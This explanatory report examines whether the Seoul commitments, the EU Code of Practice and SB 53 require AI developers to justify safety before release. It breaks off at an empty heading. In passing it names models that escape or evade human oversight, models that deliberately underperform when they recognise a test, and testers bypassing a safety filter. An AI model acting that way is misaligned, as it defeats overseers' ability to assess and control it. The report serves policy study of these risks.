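# Do the Seoul commitments, the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 make AI developers show that a model is safe before release?

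## What safety frameworks are, and how to tell who carries the burden of proof

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable general-purpose AI models describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from them. Most frameworks cover a short list of risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that conduct AI research or escape human control. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve such documents in December 2025 in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

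Three instruments now affect what companies write in their safety frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a voluntary commitment to publish frameworks. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed in 2025, as a way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53, a statute on transparency and incident reporting, has been in force since January 2026. Whether a developer must now show that a model is safe before releasing it depends on who carries the burden of proof. Rules with the same title and much the same vocabulary can differ on this. One may stop a release only when somebody has found a danger, while another may stop it until the developer has made a convincing argument that the risk is acceptable.

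### How thresholds and evaluations work

Most frameworks rest on the developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further training if those safeguards are not ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can coach a malicious novice well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The safeguards must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such coaching from the released model, and make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can undo its refusals.

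The described level of ability is a capability threshold. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. They are practical because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a developer can evaluate a model's capabilities more easily than its risk. But the developer is then measuring ability as a stand-in for the harm it needs to avoid.

Developers need a further proxy to measure the skill, because no one will let novices try to build a weapon with a laboratory and a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, describes three common approaches. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, it tests for a specific skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory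 technique. The most extensive approach is a threat simulation, in which novices work through a long stretch of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example of a cheap test, a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

Such tests can err in both directions. They can overstate a model's ability if it has memorised similar questions. They can also understate it, which is more dangerous, if testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, a task called elicitation. Different prompts, extra fine-tuning or better tools can raise the score later. A test result therefore shows roughly the least a model can do, and is much weaker evidence of the most it can do. Some developers add a safety margin, so that they act when a model nears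 the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it. Google DeepMind's paper mentions margins measured in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods.

Frameworks also differ on what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some require a set of safeguards. Others require a second assessment, which covers the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

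### The first frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was the first safety framework, and took effect on 19 September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later under the organisation's former name, ARC Evals, gave a general recipe for such policies. It asked developers to settle their limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. To set limits, a developer was to name the observations that would indicate that further scaling "is (or strongly might be) unsafe". "Is unsafe" and "strongly might be unsafe" put the burden of proof in different places, and the recipe allowed both.

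OpenAI followed later in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. According to the Carnegie paper's comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic tied specific safeguards to specific capability levels, while Google DeepMind left the matching to case-by-case judgement. In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, counted four published frameworks. The March 2025 edition of METR's comparison already included all twelve.

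*Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that developers should have to show that their models are safe, instead of a small team of auditors having to show that they are dangerous. One difficulty is that some of the evidence may come only from building the model, which the rule would forbid until the evidence existed. This seems a much smaller problem for release than for training, because a developer can test a finished model before anyone outside the company uses it.

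### Rule-in wording, rule-out wording and affirmative justification

Rule-in wording requires safeguards or a halt only once evidence shows that a model has a dangerous capability, while rule-out wording requires them unless evidence shows that it doesn't. The two lead to different decisions only when test results are unclear, which has happened more than once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review of the field, records that in 2025 several developers either saw early warning alerts or could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4.

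An affirmative safety justification goes further, because the developer must show with evidence, before release, that a model's risk is acceptable. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from industries in which the manufacturer already carries the burden of proof. In nuclear power, for example, a reactor designer must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Under the paper's proposal for AI, a regulator would name the risks and set limits on them, and the developer would have to show that the risks stay below those limits. The paper's illustrative limit for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000.

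The best-known form of such a justification is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies had traditionally assured safety by following fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics held that such rules did not push companies to think comprehensively about safety, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. It has since spread to defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles. *Safety Cases* (March 2024) proposed that AI developers use it to justify deployment.

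Unlike a completed checklist, a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues add that a frontier AI developer must show that it followed its framework and explain why doing so keeps risk acceptable, including why it chose its thresholds. In their sketch, risk is acceptable if the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.

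A safety case can still be wrong. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although practitioners mostly consider it effective, and that critics say it creates false assurance. Feakins and colleagues, who write from a safety engineering perspective, are more critical of safety cases for AI. Aircraft engines are safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and testing is one part of the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues think too many AI safety cases begin after development and rest on the fact that the developer looked for problems at deployment and found none. A safety case done badly becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic document that rubber-stamps the decision.

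### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its models on a suite of biology tasks and sets its capability threshold at 50% of tasks solved. Its framework requires safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold, but the developer has not yet built them. A new model solves 42% of the tasks, and past experience suggests that later elicitation may add 15 percentage points.

Under rule-in wording, the developer may release the model, because its score of 42% is below the 50% threshold and nothing shows that the dangerous capability is present. Rule-out wording does not allow the release. Adding 15 points to the score gives 57%, which is above the threshold, so the evidence does not show that the capability is absent. The model would have had to score below 35% to pass under that wording.

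Suppose the model had scored 30% instead. Adding the 15 points brings it to 45%, so either wording permits release. The developer would still have to give the central part of an affirmative safety justification, the reason a score below 50% means acceptable risk. It would have to show that the tasks capture the steps at which real attackers fail, that 15 points is a large enough allowance, and that the remaining chance of harm falls within a stated limit. Without that evidence, the 50% threshold is arbitrary. If the developer had set it at 60%, the original model, which scored 42%, would have passed under the rule-out wording too, without being any less dangerous.

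The developer could instead accept that the model may reach 57%, build the safeguards, and argue that they keep the residual risk low. It would then need evidence about the safeguards, and its argument would depend much less on the capability score.

### Five questions to put to a framework or a rule

Real documents seldom use any of these wordings exactly, and many mix them. A reader can tell who carries the burden of proof in a company's framework, a code or a statute by asking five questions.

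1. What happens if the evidence is inconclusive? If the release goes ahead, the wording is rule-in, whatever the heading above it. If safeguards or a halt apply, it is rule-out. A text with nothing on the point also answers the question, because a developer that has promised nothing about doubtful results is free to proceed.

2. Does the justification cover every release, or only models past a threshold? A weak model can have a safety case too, and Buhl and colleagues sketch one for current systems: it argues that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. Where a developer owes an argument only for models past the threshold, the safety of everything below rests on the threshold being in the right place.

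3. Who sets the meaning of "acceptable"? Wasil and colleagues would give the job to regulators. In company frameworks the developer does it, often loosely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against practice in other high-risk industries, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it tolerates. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole field's standard sink together.

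4. Who must be persuaded, and who can see the argument? The person to persuade may be a chief executive, a board, an outside reviewer or a regulator. Seeing the argument is a different matter from having the power to reject it: a published justification lets outsiders criticise a release that they cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

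5. What follows if the developer does not make the case? The consequence may be a halt, more safeguards, a fine or nothing at all. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. The strength of such conditions varies a lot. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision.

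A revision to a framework is substantive if it changes the answer to any of these five questions, in either direction, and relabelling if it changes only the words. The developer in the invented example would only be relabelling if it retitled its test report "safety case" and still released at 42% on the same terms. Promising to add 15 points to every score before comparing it with the threshold would be a substantive change, though a search for fashionable terms would miss it.

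### How readers go wrong

Counting how often a text uses "safety case" is therefore not a reliable way to tell who carries the burden of proof. Phrases also have to be read in context. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains both "rule out" and "affirmative case", but the affirmative case applies to models that can greatly speed up AI research. That detail matters for question 2, and a word count would miss it. A text that never uses the term "safety case" may still require a developer to make a full argument about risk under another name.

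The answer to question 1 is usually in the default clauses, which are easy to skip. They set out what applies when nobody has run the test, when results conflict, or when a safeguard is late. Footnotes can matter as much. METR describes frameworks as protocols for keeping risk at "an acceptable level", but says in a footnote to the March 2025 edition that there is no consensus on what counts as one. Wasil and colleagues write that American nuclear plants must keep the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1%, and explain in a footnote that this means 0.1% of certain other risks that the population already faces. Someone who read only the main text would think the limit was one in a thousand, which is far laxer.

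Each company defines its own levels, so the same level name can mean different things at different companies, and readers should compare the abilities described instead. A framework records what a company has promised. Stelling and colleagues, who scored only written commitments, caution that actual practice may differ.

### Timeline of the three instruments

- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Four more join later, by METR's count.
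- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force.
- 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears. From August, according to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the EU expects signatories to comply, a year before enforcement starts.
- January 2026: California's SB 53 takes effect.
- 2 August 2026: the European Commission's AI Office starts to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) also reported postponements to December 2027 and August 2028, but these concern high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act.
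- 24 August 2026: the AI Office sends model providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

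## What the Seoul commitments ask companies to show

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, the text drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Sixteen companies promised to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly, and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Companies therefore mainly had to show a document about their procedures. One framework could cover all of a company's models, and the text does not mention a separate published argument for each release.

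### The eight paragraphs

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full in the AGORA policy archive, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph I, companies assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work.

Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It checks whether a model has breached a threshold and how close it is to a breach. It must also explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Trusted outsiders, including the company's home government "as appropriate", should give input on the thresholds. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of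 risk, the safeguards in place or the context in which the model is used. Under paragraph III, they describe how they will choose and apply safeguards.

Paragraph IV covers models whose risks meet or exceed a threshold. Companies set out processes for continuing to develop and deploy such a model "only if" they judge that its residual risks, those left after safeguards, would be lower than the thresholds. They also promise that, in extreme cases, they will neither develop nor release a model if safeguards cannot bring its risks down that far.

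These two parts place the burden of proof differently. Under the first, a company must find that its safeguards are adequate before it goes ahead, so it has to wait if tests of them are inconclusive. The second would let it continue after inconclusive tests, because it has to stop only if safeguards cannot be adequate. A company could base its framework on either. Meta's wording, as METR quotes it, resembles the second, since Meta would stop development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold and cannot be mitigated".

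Paragraph IV is also hard to apply when the threshold is a capability. Refusals and monitoring can make a model less dangerous to release without changing its underlying abilities, so they do not bring it back below a capability threshold. The company needs to measure the remaining risk separately, and the Seoul text gives no method for doing so. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarizes an expert discussion held in Paris in February 2025, reports that several participants also had difficulty translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

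In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign the roles and resources needed to honour the first five paragraphs (VI). They also promise to tell the public how they are implementing these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit (VII), and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks (VIII).

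### Who carries the burden of proof

The first part of paragraph IV comes close to requiring an affirmative safety justification, because release depends on a finding that residual risk is low enough. The rest of the text weakens this condition, and the five questions show by how much.

The effect of inconclusive evidence depends on the stage. Once a model is known to have reached a threshold, doubts about its safeguards count against release, as under rule-out wording. But the commitments don't cover a company that cannot tell whether its model has reached the threshold. The developer in the earlier worked example would have to note how close its model was to the threshold, but could still release it. A signatory's own framework could resolve that doubt in favour of release. In the passage that METR reproduces, Amazon applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed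 a threshold, which is rule-in wording.

Every frontier model needs a risk assessment, but only models at or past a threshold need the finding about residual risk. Coverage is narrowed further by the definition of "frontier", which includes only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of the eight paragraphs applies to it, however capable its models have become.

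The company decides how much risk is acceptable, after any consultation it thinks appropriate. It also assesses whether the model meets that standard and judges whether its own assessment is good enough. Outsiders see what the company publishes. Paragraph VIII asks the company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company can comply by explaining that none were.

A company that does not make its case is supposed to stop itself. The commitments set no penalty and assign no one to check. Under their opening paragraph, companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve", provided they publish their reasons. A company could therefore drop the residual-risk condition, explain why in public, and arguably still comply. The EU Code of Practice later included a stricter version of this condition.

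The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. His comments appeared in the UK government's press release for the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

### Who published a framework

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added four companies to the list, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the four as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai. The following record compares the list with METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks.

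| Signed | Framework published by December 2025 | No framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (16 companies) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| February 2025 (4 companies) | Magic, Nvidia | 01.ai, MiniMax |

The fullest check at the deadline came from a watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), which graded the original sixteen companies. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that the group's tracker showed six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

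All twelve frameworks were out by March 2025, so any company in the middle column that missed the deadline was only weeks late. No other signatory published one that year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published nothing. The number of published frameworks may well have risen during 2026, since SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

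### Did the commitments matter?

The timing is the best evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to publish safety frameworks. Only three of the sixteen original signatories had a framework when they signed. Seven more later published their first, and most of the twelve frameworks appeared between October 2024 and March 2025, close to the deadline. Neither SB 53 nor the final EU Code existed yet, although companies could see drafts of the Code and may have been preparing for it.

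The Seoul commitments also had some influence on companies that had not signed them. In December 2024 a group of Chinese firms adopted their own AI Safety Commitments, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the language strikingly similar to Seoul's on testing for severe threats, transparency about models' abilities and limits, and internal organisation. Companies' frameworks also gave legislators something to build on. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a means of holding companies to account and writes them into reporting requirements, which a government could hardly do if the frameworks did not exist.

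Eight signatories published nothing, which is the first point against the commitments. No government penalised them, and the text gave governments no way to do so. Publishing a framework also did not guarantee that it contained what paragraphs II and IV describe. METR recorded whether each of twelve frameworks has capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has none. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, so a missing capability threshold is not in itself a breach, but a framework with no halting condition is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV.

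Vague wording is another problem. xAI's framework, for instance, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company it graded, and Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks' wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments.

On this evidence, the commitments probably led several companies to publish a framework sooner, and perhaps led some to publish one they would otherwise never have written. There is much less evidence that the commitments shifted the burden of proof to developers. The one clause that would have done so, the "only if" condition in paragraph IV, was the easiest to leave out or soften, and companies that did so faced nothing worse than a poor grade from a watchdog.

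### The governments' own promise

The day after the companies signed, twenty-seven countries and the European Union made a similar promise about thresholds in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They singled out two dangerous abilities, which were helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They planned to have proposals ready before the French summit.

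The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as countries agreeing "to develop shared risk thresholds". The statement itself is weaker, referring to an "ambition of developing proposals". If governments had produced such thresholds, the answer to the third question would have changed, because companies would no longer have been alone in deciding what counts as intolerable.

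Most of what followed was discussion. The OECD helped to run an expert survey in the autumn of 2024, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues published the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), six months after the French summit. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them and that public authorities should be able to enforce them. They also worried that companies might understate risks to stay below a threshold. But they reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold, and they were not asked directly whether thresholds were the right tool.

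The other result was a two-hour session near Paris on 7 February 2025, which the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute organised as a side event of the summit. It ended with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. By then the companies had at least produced documents under their promise, but the governments had not agreed on a shared threshold under theirs.

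### From the Paris summit to the Paris Call

The French summit was supposed to hold the companies accountable. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that the official programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. Another RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, adds that presentations on the frameworks took place in hotels around Paris, hastily arranged by the participating organisations. Fifty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration on open and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, did not.

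At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made new voluntary promises on different subjects. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) says they cover research into how people use AI and testing in more languages. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a shift in international attention from safety to the spread of the technology.

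The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 returned to the subject of safety and names the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The list remained open, and a day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, with Britain and Japan among the governments added. Only five of the twenty Seoul signatories appear on either list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

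The Paris Call goes further than Seoul in one respect, because its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Where such standards exist, someone other than the company decides what is acceptable. The developers' specific promises are looser. They will disclose known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and build mechanisms to shut down models within their control. The signatories also plan a common framework for evaluating and managing risk, but set no date for it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The declaration also does not make release conditional on a finding about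 residual risk, so the 2024 Seoul text is still more demanding on that point.

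## What the EU Code of Practice requires before a model is released

Under the Seoul commitments, a company needed a finding about a model's residual risk before release only if the model had reached a threshold, and companies monitored their own compliance. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice extends that requirement to all of the most advanced models that a signatory puts on the European market. Before release, the company must determine that the model's risks are acceptable and write down why. Signing is voluntary, but the Code rests on a statute that the European Commission can enforce with fines.

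### How the Code fits into the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company that offers such a model (the "provider") must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and give it adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 does not define how much risk is acceptable or require a written argument that a model is safe enough to release.

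That requirement comes from the Code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments that a provider can follow to meet Article 55. Yoshua Bengio, who had said that regulation would have to accompany the Seoul commitments, chaired one of the working groups that wrote the chapter. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the chapter's opening objectives state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

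A provider that does not sign the Code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It must still assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not have to use the Code's acceptance criteria or write the justification the Code requires. How much it would have to show instead depends on what the Commission accepts.

Under Article 101 of the Act, as passed in 2024, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the Commission can also request information, seek access to a model and have it recalled. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and these powers since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The postponements that Xinhua reported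 in 2026 concern other parts of the Act.

### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed twenty-one companies that had signed the whole Code. Eight of them had also signed the Seoul commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Cohere and IBM. The other thirteen were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI, another Seoul signatory, signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

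The safety chapter has no practical effect on many of these companies because they have no model advanced enough to fall under Article 55. The chapter's drafters assumed that only five to fifteen providers worldwide would have such a model.

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the drafting groups, recorded in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign the Code. Nvidia, Samsung and the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul are not on the Commission's list of signatories, but they may not have refused. A company may be absent because it has no model in scope or does not offer one in the EU.

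### The steps before release

A signatory writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory then does a full risk assessment of each model at least once before putting it on the market. Lighter tests during development can trigger a full assessment earlier.

The company first identifies the risks. For every model, it must consider four: help with CBRN weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, using a list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, threats to privacy and concentration of power. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

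Next the company analyses each risk. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent testers must also evaluate the model. If the company searches early and still finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without them, but it must treat the missing tests as additional uncertainty. The company then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, and may use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number.

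Measure 4.1 covers the acceptance criteria and requires the company to define "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds, for each compulsory risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company must describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and justify why this approach keeps risk acceptable. Like the Seoul text, the Code gives no method for inferring a level of risk from a capability, but it requires the company to justify the method it uses.

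The company must apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The risk may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because testers did not draw out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail, because people circumvent, disable or subvert them.

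The chapter does not fix the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" to the risk.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must do the same if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

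The company explains the decision in the Model Report, which it must complete before putting the model on the market. Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed justification" of why the model's risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. The company must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It must state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs.

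This is an affirmative safety justification, although the chapter never uses the phrase "safety case".

### A hypothetical Model Report

Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example signs the Code. Its model scored 42% on the biology tasks, below the 50% threshold, but later elicitation might add 15 points.

The developer must assess CBRN risk, so it starts with a scenario in which a person with basic laboratory training uses the model to overcome the practical problems that usually stop beginners, and produces a known pathogen. It sets its first tier at a score of 50% and its second at 75%. It must justify the first tier with evidence that links scores to harm. It might cite a laboratory trial in which beginners who used an older model, which scored 48%, did no better than beginners who used only the internet.

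Such evidence is expensive and often missing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template that companies can adapt, suggests several public biology benchmarks but notes that their scores don't map clearly to real-world harm. A developer with only benchmark scores would struggle to explain why it set its threshold at 50%.

With the 15-point margin, the model's score becomes 57%, so the developer has to treat it as having reached the first tier, for which its framework requires safeguards. The developer builds a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests. Hired testers get past the filter in 2% of attempts. The developer expects outsiders to find better methods after release, so it assumes a rate of 6%. Under its framework, the risk at this tier is acceptable if the rate stays below 10% and the developer closes the accounts of people who repeatedly try to get past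 the filter.

In the Model Report, the developer then has to explain why these figures make the risk acceptable. If 6% of attempts succeed, an attacker with unlimited attempts needs about seventeen, on average, for each piece of help, so the filter alone would only slow them down. The argument depends on the developer noticing the attempts and closing the account well before the seventeenth, and on the attacker being unable to open new accounts easily. The developer would need test results for both.

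It would also have to list the conditions that would undermine the argument, such as a published technique that adds more than 15 points to the score, a way round the filter that works more than 10% of the time, theft of the model's weights, or a decision to connect the model to laboratory equipment. It would name the people who approved the release and describe whether the outside evaluators' findings changed anything. It would also need similar arguments for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and a judgement about the overall risk.

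A developer that wanted to avoid building the filter could choose a margin of 5 points, which would make the adjusted score 47%, below the first tier. But the margin has to reflect how accurate earlier assessments were, and this developer's experience suggests a margin of 15 points. It would have to justify the smaller margin in a document that the AI Office reads.

### Who has to be convinced

A signatory may proceed only after it has determined that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin included. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against release, and finding no danger is not enough. The wording requires signatories to rule out unacceptable risk and, unlike Seoul's, also covers doubts about whether a model has reached a threshold.

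The rule covers every model in the Act's systemic-risk category, even one far below the company's lowest tier, though the justification for such a weak model may be short. The rule doesn't cover less advanced models outside that category. A company has to submit the Model Report only when it puts a model on the market, so the AI Office may receive no justification for a model the company uses only internally.

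The provider still decides what "acceptable" means. Samwald and colleagues give no maximum probability or number of deaths, unlike Wasil and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues in their sketches. Two signatories could get the same results from the same tests, reach opposite decisions, and both complete every part of the Model Report. Qualitative estimates make this more likely, because companies may disagree about whether the same risk is "moderate" or "high".

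A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, which limits how far it can fit its criteria to that model. It may revise the framework later if it records what changed and why. The Code does not make clear whether a company can revise its tiers within those last two weeks.

Before release, only the people inside the company who approve releases have to accept the argument. The company must also send it to the AI Office, but does not need the Office's approval. It may send the report on the day it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends the argument itself without delay. Officials could therefore have the argument for three weeks with few of the test results behind it.

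The public may see much less than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish a summary of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it need not include the justification. The Code thus requires less publication than the Seoul commitments, under which companies had to publish their frameworks, although the AI Office sees far more than any government was due to see under those commitments.

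A company that fails to make its case must not release the model. If it releases it anyway, it has broken a voluntary code and lost its simplest way of showing that it complies with Article 55. The Commission can then use its powers under the Act, including recalls and fines. These consequences are much heavier than those under the Seoul commitments, but they would come after the release, and only if officials read the report closely enough to find the problem.

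### Lighter rules for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company can skip some of these steps for a new model if it shows that the model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Appendix 2 sets three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk. And the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. It must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

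A company does not have to have outside evaluators test a model that qualifies. It can also skip the public summary and the six-monthly updates that its most capable models would otherwise need. It still has to determine that the risks are acceptable, write a justification and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies.

This is reasonable for a smaller or slightly altered version of a model that a company has already assessed thoroughly. But the reference model need not have gone through the Code's process. A company can use any model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, as long as it knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The model's earlier release then takes the place of a full assessment, so the comparison is only as reliable as the decision to release the reference model.

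Small increases could also add up if a company compares each new model with the previous one and disregards a minor gain every time. The latest model may then be well ahead of the one that outsiders last tested. The required safety margin should limit this, but the company sets it. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped.

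### What changed between the third draft and the final text

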